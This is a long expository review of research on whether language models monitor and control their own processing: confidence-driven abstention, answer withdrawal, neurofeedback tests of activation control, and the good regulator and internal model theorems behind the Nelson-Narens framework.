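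The framework's condition concerns the source of a model's information, and comparing the model with an outside observer is still a useful way to check it. If an observer who sees only the text does as well as the model, the model may have used only the text. If the model does better, some of its information probably came from elsewhere.

The temperature reports fail that condition. An outsider could match them, and they followed the style the prompt had asked for and hardly depended on the temperature. The injection experiments are much better evidence that information about a network's internal state can reach its reports, although those reports are unreliable and contain little about what changed.

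These results do not show how much of this information concerns the model's ordinary processing. An injected vector for "dust" is not a step in recalling a fact, and such vectors do not occur in normal use. Gemma's stored confidence is a more natural case because it concerns an answer the model has just given, but it seems to depend mainly on the finished answer, which an outside observer could also evaluate.

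## Whether self-assessment controls what a network does

A thermostat controls a furnace by switching it on and off. Nelson and Narens used this example in their 1994 restatement to point out that a meta level can also change how the furnace works. Their 1990 definition of control covers both cases.

The woman asked for the capital of Australia uses on–off control when she starts searching, holds back "Sydney" or gives up. She controls the process when she switches from going through city names to thinking of where the parliament sits. A language model would have on–off control if its confidence affected whether it answered, and control of the process if it could alter its own activations while it worked. Researchers have tested for both, and the evidence for on–off control is much stronger.

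### Abstaining when confidence is low

Gemma 3 27B stores a confidence signal soon after it answers, but that signal is part of control only if it changes what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects the decision to answer. They gave Gemma, GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

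In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, so the chance to abstain could not have influenced their log-probability confidence. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided GPT-4o's scores by 4.1 before computing probabilities, which has the same effect as a high sampling temperature. They chose 4.1 using a separate set of questions so that confidence would match accuracy. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

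In the second phase, the models received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

Kumaran and colleagues then used a logistic rule to predict these decisions:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

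Here $C$ is the model's confidence from the first phase, and $D$ measures how easy the question is. $D$ is the share of 20 runs, with the options in different positions, in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. The researchers fitted the constants $\beta$ to the data. A negative $\beta_C$ means that the model abstains less often when it is more confident.

Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty did, and better than the meaning of the question or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia. When the researchers included all of these in one model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was only reacting to questions that looked hard. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

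The rule also gives a confidence threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77% for GPT-4o, but the coefficients they report for confidence alone, 2.746 and −4.871, give 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The exact value is therefore uncertain.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only five percentage points, a small gain for the number of questions it skipped. Koriat and Goldsmith's students gained far more when they wrote their own answers and skipped about half of the questions. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a model can act on its confidence without becoming much more reliable.

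### Changing confidence by steering

To test whether confidence causes abstention or only predicts it, Kumaran and colleagues used the third phase to steer Gemma with the confidence vector described earlier, on 500 questions they had not used to build it. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

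Steering could have produced this change in two ways. It could have changed the model's confidence, or it could have changed the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The researchers separated the two with a mediation analysis:

1. They measured how far one unit of steering moved probability from the abstain option to the best answer. The shift was about 0.11.
2. They measured how much such a shift reduced the log-odds of abstaining. The coefficient was −5.15.
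3. They multiplied the two, which gave an effect through confidence of −0.55 before rounding.
4. They divided this by the total effect of steering, −0.82, which gave 67%.

The same method attributed 26% of the effect to changes in the decision rule.

The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure of confidence included the probability of the abstain option. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was the most probable. A shift of probability away from that option is therefore almost the same as abstaining less. The steering vector may likewise partly be a direction for choosing option five, because it contrasts large and small margins over the abstain option.

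A vector built from the first phase, when the models could not abstain, would have avoided this problem. Kumaran and colleagues used activations from the second phase because they wanted the vector to come from the setting where they would apply it. Their experiment shows that a direction related to confidence strongly affects abstention, but not how much of the effect comes from confidence in the answer itself.

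Steering also did little to make Gemma withhold wrong answers rather than right ones. At the strongest low-confidence setting, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the strongest high-confidence setting, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If Gemma had kept the answers most likely to be correct, its accuracy should have differed more between the two settings.

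### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than $T$% confident, and varied $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T^* = -97.6 + 1.80\,C$$

with confidence $C$ in percent and a small term for difficulty left out. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T^* = C$. Suppose GPT-4o is 80% confident. Then $T^* = -97.6 + 1.80 \times 80 \approx 46$, so it is already as likely to abstain as to answer when the prompt asks for only 46% confidence. If the prompt asks for 80%, the fitted rule predicts that it will abstain about three times in four. Even at 100% confidence, $T^*$ is only about 82, so under a threshold of 90% it would abstain more often than it answered.

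GPT-4o therefore responded about equally to the instruction and to its own confidence, but it was much too cautious. Students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study similarly changed their threshold when the penalty for a wrong answer changed.

The slope of 1.80 means that one extra point of confidence offsets a 1.80-point increase in the instructed threshold. The slope was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma almost never abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably when $T$ was 100. The link between confidence and abstention thus depends partly on how the prompt is phrased.

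### Whether abstaining requires a meta level

A sceptic could explain these results without any meta level. The network divides probability among the four answers and the abstain option, and it may abstain only because no answer gets much. A single process would then choose among five options, and "confidence" would mean only the probability of the leading answer.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from verbal confidence, which the models gave in a separate run. In all four models, verbal confidence predicted abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for log-probability confidence, although it was the worse of the two at separating right answers from wrong ones. Something besides the strength of the leading answer therefore seems to affect whether a model abstains.

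Kumaran and colleagues also used a linear probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered, in the phase without an abstain option. The probe predicted both kinds of confidence, and neither measure added much to what the activations already contained. The researchers consider this consistent with a second-order account but do not claim it establishes one.

They also suggest that models reassess the options before abstaining. In the second phase, Gemma's original choice was still the strongest of the four options 77.5% of the time when it answered, but only 66.9% of the time when it abstained. If Gemma reconsiders the options when its confidence is low, its control goes slightly beyond choosing whether to answer. But the new prompt alone could have changed its preference, since weak preferences are easier to overturn.

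### Withdrawing an answer already given

A model can also act on its confidence after it has answered. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 items in six tasks, covering areas such as learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the tasks, Cacioli asked the model after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet on it. These questions were adapted from Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments.

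The main measure is the withdraw delta:

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a delta of 40 percentage points, while one that withdraws both at the same rate has a delta of zero.

Cacioli found three profiles. Five models, including four of Google's Gemini models, kept nearly every answer, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were right. Eight models were selective, with an average delta of at least 15 points. The remaining six had weaker or less consistent patterns.

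Cacioli describes the models that kept every answer as consistent with monitoring without control. But a delta near zero is also consistent with no monitoring, because a model with no information about its errors would also keep every answer. Good monitoring with a very low threshold for keeping an answer would produce the same result. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need a separate measure of confidence, such as a graded rating or a probe, and would have to check whether it predicted the errors that the model failed to withdraw.

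Monitoring failed on six items that Cacioli designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, yet they kept every answer and bet on it. Koriat and Goldsmith's students similarly trusted their confidence on deceptive questions.

In the sixth task, models first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earned full credit, a correct answer after a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter.

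| Model | Average withdraw delta | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 points | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 points | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 points | 98.6% |
| Gemma 27B | +10.9 points | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 points | at least 97% |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 withdrew many of their wrong answers but almost never asked for help beforehand. Cacioli concludes that the two models monitor their answers without regulating their approach in advance. Haiku 4.5 did both, asking for a hint on 13.9% of the items.

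The scoring offers a simpler explanation for much of this. An answer given after a hint earns at most half credit, so asking for a hint improves the expected score only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right without it. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.91 on the task, which means that about nine in ten of its direct answers were right. Nearly always answering directly was therefore sensible, and asking for hints on exactly the questions it would get wrong would have raised its score by only about four percentage points. The result does show that Sonnet 4.6 failed to pick out those few questions.

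Some of the deltas also rest on very few errors. The largest was Sonnet 4.6's 93 points on a task about comparing quantities, where it made only two mistakes in 88 items. Each model saw each item only once. When Cacioli moved the cut-offs for the profiles by five points, nine or ten of the 20 models changed profile. The contrast between models that withdraw selectively and models that keep everything is probably real, but the scores of individual models are rough.

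It is also debatable whether withdrawing an answer in this test counts as control. Withdrawing an answer did not change it, and the model did not try again. The choice to keep or withdraw may therefore be more like a two-level confidence rating than like the woman's decision not to say "Sydney".

### Effort and the use of an outside controller

A person who is unsure of a question will think longer about it without being asked. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* examines whether language models also adjust their effort without being told to. The researchers gave nine models 100 problems in text, code and images. Each model rated its chance of success before solving a problem and rated its answer afterwards. The researchers call the later rating a judgment of learning, although it is closer to retrospective confidence.

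In most of the models, higher ratings went with more correct answers. But the ratings were not consistently related to the length of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's models tended to write less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more. The researchers conclude that the models have useful self-knowledge but do not reliably use it to control their effort.

Reasoning length is an uncertain measure of control, because more effort is not always the right response to doubt. A model that reasons longer when it expects to succeed could be following the same policy as people who search longer when their feeling of knowing is stronger. Anthropic's models might instead be stopping early on problems that seem easy, which is also a reasonable policy. In either case, the rating and the length are only correlated, and the problem's difficulty could affect both.

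The researchers then built a program, which they call a metacognitive harness, to act on the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.6:

1. The model rates whether it knows how to solve the problem, without trying to solve it.
2. It solves the problem and rates its answer.
3. A classifier trained on the ratings from the 100 earlier problems either accepts the answer or starts another attempt.
4. In a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and stated doubts, but not its earlier reasoning. The prompt tells it to try a different method.
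5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one of the answers without seeing the ratings.

The harness hides the ratings from the judge because they vary much less between attempts at one problem than between problems. The ratings help identify problems that need more work but are a poor guide to which attempt succeeded.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* reports that the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks. The harness averaged 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and combining them reached only 53.7% and cost $1.42.

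Accuracy rose most, from 16% to 42%, on questions where the model had rated its first answer low. It fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on questions where the first rating was high. The ratings were therefore a reasonable guide to where extra attempts would help, although questions with low initial accuracy also leave more room for improvement.

A smaller test raises doubts about how much the ratings themselves contributed. On 100 questions, accuracy was 44% with a single attempt, 47% with the full harness, and 45.7% with random retries that used the same average number of attempts as the harness. Random retries therefore achieved more than half of the gain, and with only 100 questions, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

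Even if the ratings account for much of the larger gain, the network in this design only monitors itself, while the classifier and the harness around it control what it does. The combined system fits the framework the same way MIDCA does, because its designers decided which parts would monitor and which would act. The harness also does slightly more than start and stop attempts, since the doubts it passes to the model can lead it to try a new method.

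The evidence for on–off control within a network is good but narrow. Changing Gemma's activations along a direction related to confidence changes how often it abstains, and confidence predicts abstention in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed. But the prompts explicitly included the option to abstain. There is much less evidence that models use their confidence to manage their work when nobody asks them to.

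### Learning to change activations from feedback

To test for control of the process, researchers have borrowed a method called neurofeedback. In a typical experiment with people, a scanner records someone's brain activity while she looks at a frightening picture. A computer converts the activity into a score and shows it to her, and she tries to lower it using any mental strategy she likes. If she succeeds, she has changed how her brain responds to the same picture.

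Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this for Llama and Qwen models. They first chose a direction in the activations. One direction separated descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and these often had no clear meaning. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the tokens, measured how far the average lay along the chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1.

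The researchers then gave the model up to 256 labelled sentences without explaining what the labels meant. In a reporting task, the model predicted the label of a new sentence. Its predictions improved with more examples and were best for the moral direction. Two other tasks tested control. In the explicit task, the model had to write a new sentence that would produce a given label. In the implicit task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards the label while processing it.

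The models succeeded at the explicit task, and larger models generally did better. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes pushed its activations beyond their usual range. Control in the implicit task was much weaker, and in the early layers it was close to zero.

The control was also imprecise. Prompts aimed at one of the leading principal components were usually less effective at shifting it than prompts aimed at other directions. This is hard to explain if the model had identified the component and was adjusting it.

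Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could succeed without any access to its activations. If most sentences with label 1 describe kind acts, the model can notice this from the text and write another such sentence. The words will then move its activations in the moral direction, just as they would if someone else had written them. Aoki and colleagues raise a similar concern about the implicit task, since the examples still reveal what the labels mean.

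They therefore designed a test in which the model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, it received a score from 0 to 100 from a probe on its activations. In the prompt, they told the model to maximise the score but not how it was calculated. Because the sentence never changed, the model could not raise the score by choosing better words. An observer who saw only the conversation could not work out what the score measured, so the test also met the condition of privileged access.

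In the first condition, the score was higher when the probe classified the activations as positive, moral or true. In the second, it was higher when the probe classified them as the opposite, and in the third it was random. If a model could control its activations, the probe's output should have risen in the first condition and fallen in the second. For sentiment at the middle layer, the output rose in all three.

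Aoki and colleagues compared the two rewarded conditions in 120 tests, covering four models, three kinds of content, five layers and two measures. The difference was in the predicted direction and statistically significant in 45 of them. All the effects were small (less than half a standard deviation for the probe's output), and they varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45 significant results, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6.

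Forty-five significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, even though the tests are not independent. But a difference between the conditions may not reflect control. A model that reads a series of high scores may process a neutral sentence as slightly more positive, much as it would after reading good news. When the score increases with positivity, a sentence that already seems fairly positive gets a high score, which could move the model's activations further in the same direction. Aoki and colleagues also accept that failing their test does not rule out the ability.

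### Separating the writer from the network being measured

Aoki and colleagues' objection explains how a model could succeed by choosing words, but their experiment does not show that models did this when they wrote freely. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested this by separating the writer, which produces the sentences, from the subject, which processes them. The score comes from the subject's activations, but the writer sees it and tries to raise or lower it.

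If a model uses access to its own activations to choose sentences, it should move its own score more than an equally skilled outside writer can. The researchers tried all 25 pairings of five models, including each model with itself. They used 42 measures of the activations, most chosen to be hard to guess from the text. For every pairing, they compared the results with conversations with random scores.

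Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points over 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. These changes are substantial, since about 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. The other three models hardly moved their scores.

To find out whether Gemma and Qwen had an advantage with their own activations, the researchers fitted a simple sum to the 20 pairings of different models:

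$$\text{effect of } W \text{ on } S \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

Here $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the skill of the writer, and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's score moves. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 12, and its own score is easy to move, which adds 3. The model should then move its own score by 20 points. If it moves it by 30, the extra 10 suggest that it used information that outside writers lack.

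None of the five models moved its own score significantly more than the sum predicted. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores about as much as their own. They had learned from the conversation which sentences worked, and this seems to explain most or all of their success.

A model might also change how it processes sentences regardless of who wrote them. Comparing writers would not reveal this, because the effect would look like a score that is easy to change. But the scores of Gemma and Qwen hardly changed when weak writers supplied the sentences, so any such effect must have been small.

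Baldelli and colleagues tested for it directly by supplying the same sentence at every turn, as Aoki and colleagues had done. They ran 30 turns with each of ten models and compared conversations that asked for a higher score with ones that asked for a lower score. By the end, the two kinds of conversation differed by 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 for the related Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven models, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero.

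These effects are even smaller relative to the earlier 24 points than the numbers suggest, because the 24 points are a shift in one direction, while the 1.8 points are the whole gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it. Telling the two Qwen models how the score was calculated made no difference, but Gemma showed an effect only when it had this information.

These effects are small, but they are the best evidence so far that a network can change its own processing on instruction. The words of the sentence were the same, and the activations moved in the instructed direction. The design also addresses much of the worry about Aoki and colleagues' results, because the same measure produced the scores under both instructions. However, the researchers could not rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is told to raise its score than when it is told to lower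 it. They also do not know how a score given to the model as text influences its activations for the sentence.

In Nelson and Narens's example, a meta level that could change how the furnace works would need information about how well the furnace was heating the house. In the neurofeedback experiments, the researchers measured the activations and gave the model the result, so the monitoring came from outside the model. The model also only had to repeat or process a sentence, and changing its activations did not help it do this better. A closer test would be to give a model a difficult question without an outside score and check whether its own low confidence changed how it searched for the answer.

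## Why the meta level is said to need a model

In Nelson and Narens's second principle, the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, such as a mental simulation. This is more than a network needs to change its search when its confidence is low, which it could do by following a single rule, such as "if in doubt, try another cue". When Nelson and Narens state the principle, they support it only with a theorem about machines that keep outcomes steady, so the case for the principle depends on what that theorem proves.

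### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances, $D$, include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light. The state of the system, $S$, covers the bird and the gun. The regulator is in the hunter's brain, and its actions are $R$. Together, $R$ and $S$ determine the outcome, $Z = \psi(R, S)$, which is a hit or a miss.

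One could call a regulator good if it always produces a hit. For the theorem, however, Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimizes it. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state, $h: S \to R$.

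Suppose a student has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items to learn, and the regulator sets the study time for each. The table gives the outcomes.

| Item | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Learned | Overlearned | Overlearned |
| Medium | Not learned | Learned | Learned |
| Hard | Not learned | Not learned | Learned |

She gives medium items 10 seconds and hard items 20, but tosses a coin to choose between 5 and 10 seconds for easy ones. Five-sixths of the items end up learned and one-sixth overlearned, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.65 bits. (The fractions match a worked example in Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).) If she always gives easy items 5 seconds, every item ends up learned and the entropy falls to zero.

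The proof generalises this improvement:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another.
2. Make it choose the outcome that is more common overall a little more often. The distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, which always lowers the entropy.
3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. In any one state, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome.
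4. If it still varies between such actions, the variation makes no difference. Keep one action for each state and drop the others, and the action is a function of the state.

The medium items illustrate the last step, since the student could toss a coin to choose between 10 and 20 seconds for each one and still learn everything. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator is optimal, but call it "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore does not apply to every good regulator, despite the paper's title.

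Entropy is also an odd measure of success, because it contains no target. Suppose easy items are always learned and hard ones never are, so the student's choices affect only the medium ones. If half the items are easy, a quarter medium and a quarter hard, learning the medium items gives an entropy of 0.81 bits and leaving them gives 1 bit. If half are hard and a quarter easy, these values swap, and the optimal student, who minimizes entropy, leaves the medium items unlearned. The optimal regulator can therefore depend on how common each state is, although Harwood writes that it does not. Conant and Ashby themselves expected the mapping to change with the frequencies.

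Nelson and Narens cite the good regulator theorem for systems that pursue a goal, but its proof does not involve goals. The proof defines the best regulator as the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, so a regulator that produces the same bad outcome every time counts as optimal.

### From a mapping to a mental simulation

The student could memorise the table and follow it without knowing how study leads to learning. A thermostat that measures the outdoor temperature and sets the heating from a fixed chart meets the theorem's condition in the same way.

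Even a constant action can meet this condition. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its angle counts as a function of the hole's location even though it does not depend on that location. Similarly, if the student did not mind overlearning, she could give every item 20 seconds and would need no monitoring.

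Conant and Ashby recognized that the word "model" can cover very different things. Their examples include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that gets only the connections right. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. They remark that one could make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions, including the one in their title, but they think their own case is distinctive enough to be worth stating.

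Three further gaps separate the theorem from the second principle, the first being that the theorem concerns only behaviour. In a follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood stresses that such results constrain how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, but not its internal structure. The theorem would not distinguish two students who chose identical study times, even if one imagined how each item would fare on the test and the other used the memorised rule.

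Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly. A meta level's information is imperfect, and people who have just read a word pair often misjudge whether they have learned it. Any argument that the meta level needs a model should therefore cover a meta level that can be wrong.

Finally, Conant and Ashby conclude that the brain must model its environment, whereas Nelson and Narens need one part of a mind to model another. The theorem can be carried over by treating the object level as the meta level's environment, because it defines the system and the regulator by their roles. The state of an item in memory becomes $S$, the study time $R$, and the result on the test $Z$. But in the proof the regulator's action affects only the outcome and leaves $S$ unchanged, while in the framework control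 changes the object level. When the woman tries a new cue for the capital of Australia, different names come to mind, and her next decision has to start from those names. Conant and Ashby allow their variables to depend on earlier times, but they do not work out how a regulator should act on a system that its own actions keep changing.

### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, is a more demanding result from control theory about systems that change over time. Wonham (2018) divides it into two assertions. The first is that a controller that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly must contain an internal model. The second is that a controller whose perfect regulation survives small changes in the system's parameters must have both error feedback and an internal model.

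A controller might use motors to keep a platform level on a regular swell. Its only input is the error, which is the platform's tilt. Once the platform is perfectly level, the error is zero and the controller gets no more information about the waves. But the motors still have to push in time with the waves, so the controller must produce the rhythm itself.

Conant and Ashby thought that regulation by error could never be perfect. A cow's brain, for example, raises the body's heat production only after the blood has cooled. The platform escapes this limit only because the swell is regular, which lets the controller match it after some early errors.

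*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation of Wonham's general version, sets out two assumptions behind the proof. The first is that, while the outcomes are good, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The second is that someone who watched the controller for long enough could work out the state in which the whole system started. If two different states of the whole system went with the same controller state, the controller would run through the same sequence in both cases and an observer could never tell them apart, which contradicts the second assumption. Each state of the whole system must therefore have its own controller state, and the two must change in step.

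This adds time, which the 1970 theorem lacks, but the resulting model fits the second principle badly. In Nelson and Narens's framework, monitoring keeps the model up to date, whereas this controller receives no outside information as long as regulation succeeds. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that an observer can interpret such a controller as holding beliefs about its environment that change over time, but that what the controller observes never makes a real difference to those beliefs. A meta level built this way could follow a memory search only if the search ran on a predictable schedule.

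Thobani objects that the principle's definition of a model is still too loose. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring matches the height of the ground under the wheel, and on suitable terrain the spring meets the definition. Yet nobody could use the spring to predict the ground ahead, because it responds only to the ground currently under the wheel.

Even a rock on a beach can keep matching its environment when cut off from it, so this ability is not enough to show that a controller has a model. Suppose high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, and its radioactive decay serves as a clock. Its position and clock together determine the height of the current wave, so with suitable grouping the rock's states correspond to the waves one for one. The rock does not use this correspondence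 for anything. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that a system can use to succeed at a task.

### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's repair comes closer to what Nelson and Narens need. It gives the regulator an observation, $X$, instead of a perfect view of the state, $S$. If the regulator maximises expected utility and does not vary its actions needlessly, its action depends only on the probabilities $P(S \mid X)$. Two observations that give the same probabilities for the states therefore lead to the same action. Harwood's follow-up proves a similar result for minimum entropy. Both results show only that the regulator behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities.

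To show that it must store them, Wentworth splits the information into two parts. The regulator first sees $X$ and keeps some record of it, $M$. Later it sees $Y$, which determines what decision it faces, and then it acts. Four conditions together force the record to be a model:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to carry information from the first observation to the later decision.
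- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later decisions vary enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one decision calls for different actions.

The record $M$ has to distinguish observations that give different probabilities, because some later decision will depend on the difference. Distinguishing observations that give the same probabilities would waste storage. $M$ must therefore correspond one-to-one with $P(S \mid X)$.

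Koriat and Goldsmith's test, with a small change, shows how this applies to memory. Suppose a student thinks of an answer but learns the penalty for a wrong one only later. She should answer only if her chance of being right is above a threshold, which rises with the penalty. If a right answer always earns one shekel and a wrong one always costs one, she need only remember whether her chance was above 0.5. But that is not enough if the penalty can vary. At a penalty of three shekels the threshold is 0.75, so she should give an answer with a chance of 0.8 and withhold one with a chance of 0.6. If any penalty is possible, she has to remember the chance itself.

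This argument gives a good reason to think a meta level needs something like graded confidence, but it assumes perfect decisions made with the least possible storage, which neither people nor trained networks achieve. It also supports only a record of how likely each state is, not an account of how the object level reached that state or what it will do next.

### Models that an observer attributes

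The most general repair applies to every good regulator, but it uses a weaker notion of having a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if there is at least one set of joint agent-environment states that contains only desired states and that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then list the environment states that accompany each agent state in this set, and treat that list as what the agent believes.

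A simple thermostat shows how the construction works. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 24, and leaves it unchanged in between. Once the system is running, the heating is on only when the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and off only when the room is between 21 and 24. An observer can therefore say that when the heating is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is between 20 and 23 degrees.

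These beliefs also update consistently. From "20 to 23" and a step of heating, a reasoner would infer "21 to 24". If the sensor then reads 24, the thermostat switches off, and the belief attributed to it becomes "21 to 24", which includes the true value. This belief is less precise than the reading, which the definition permits. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goal is met.

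The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere it should be. A detective's beliefs depend heavily on the evidence, changing as clues rule out suspects. Virgo and colleagues allow for everything between these extremes, but they do not take the doorstop's model seriously. They also hold that the model depends partly on the observer, who chooses the agent's boundary and goal.

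In their theorem, the model is always of the environment, even when the agent is regulating its own internal state. If the agent is a whole person regulating her memory, she would therefore have a model of the world. For the model to be of the object level, the observer has to draw the boundary between agent and environment inside her, with the meta level as the agent and the object level as its environment. Nelson and Narens define "meta" relatively, which permits this boundary, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to any other.

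### Whether the model has to represent mental states

Philosophers disagree about what a model of one's own thinking would have to contain. When the woman doubts "Sydney", she might represent her own state of mind, in a thought such as "I am not sure I remember this". Or she might notice only that the name came slowly and that something about it does not fit.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the demanding view. He argues that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the ability they use to attribute beliefs, wishes and doubts to others, which psychologists call mindreading. On this view, a feeling of uncertainty is metacognitive only if the person judges that she is uncertain.

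Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, traces the rival view to a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They described behaviour as a loop that compares the current state with the desired one, acts to reduce the difference and compares again. Proust reads Nelson and Narens's framework as a loop of this kind applied to thinking. On this view, much metacognition works through feelings, such as a sense of ease or of knowing, that respond to how the processing is going rather than to its content. A second, explicit kind of metacognition involves concepts of mental states, as when a student reasons that she is usually bad at geography.

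Proust's evidence comes from animals and small children. Twenty-month-olds turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. Three-year-olds skip questions they would get wrong, even if they fail the standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs. Carruthers replies that simple reward learning may explain such behaviour, and computer simulations have shown that it could explain the earlier animal experiments. But when rats sorted smells, the firing of some neurons tracked how certain the choice was and was unrelated to recent rewards, which is hard to explain by simple reward learning.

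Defenders of mindreading also object that if unconscious prediction and feedback were enough for metacognition, keeping one's balance would count as metacognition too. Those on Proust's side answer that metacognition assesses the quality of information, in activities such as remembering or solving a problem, and that it involves conscious feelings. Nelson and Narens could accept the first point, since their object level consists of cognitive processes, but the second goes beyond their three principles, which do not mention feelings.

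On balance, the evidence favours Proust's view that monitoring does not need concepts of mental states. It gives less support to the second principle, because a child could skip a hard question in response to a single signal of uncertainty, without simulating her memory. The framework leaves the format of the model open, so Carruthers's condition is an addition to it. A language model that abstains when its confidence is low might satisfy Proust's account of monitoring and still fail Carruthers's test.

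### Grades of model

"Model" means several things in the theorems and the philosophers' dispute, and these can be ordered roughly by how much they require.

| Kind of model | What it requires | Example from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Actions that depend on the object level's state | A fixed study time for each kind of item |
| Tracker | An internal state that changes in step with the object level | A sense of ease that rises and falls during a search |
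| Stored estimate | A record of the likely state, available for decisions not yet known | Confidence kept until the penalty is announced |
| Updated estimate | Revision of that record after each action and observation | A lower chance of success after ten seconds with no result |
| Simulation | Predictions of what the object level would do, including under actions not yet taken | A forecast of how much each study strategy would help |

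Behaviour in one fixed task cannot distinguish a mapping from the richer kinds of model, since a long enough list of rules can imitate any of them. But if a researcher changes the payoffs after the original information has gone and the system still decides well, it must have stored an estimate. To test for a simulation, the researcher can ask the system to predict what would happen if the object level did something it has not yet done, then compare the prediction with the result. A tracker like the bicycle spring would fail this test because it cannot respond until the event occurs.

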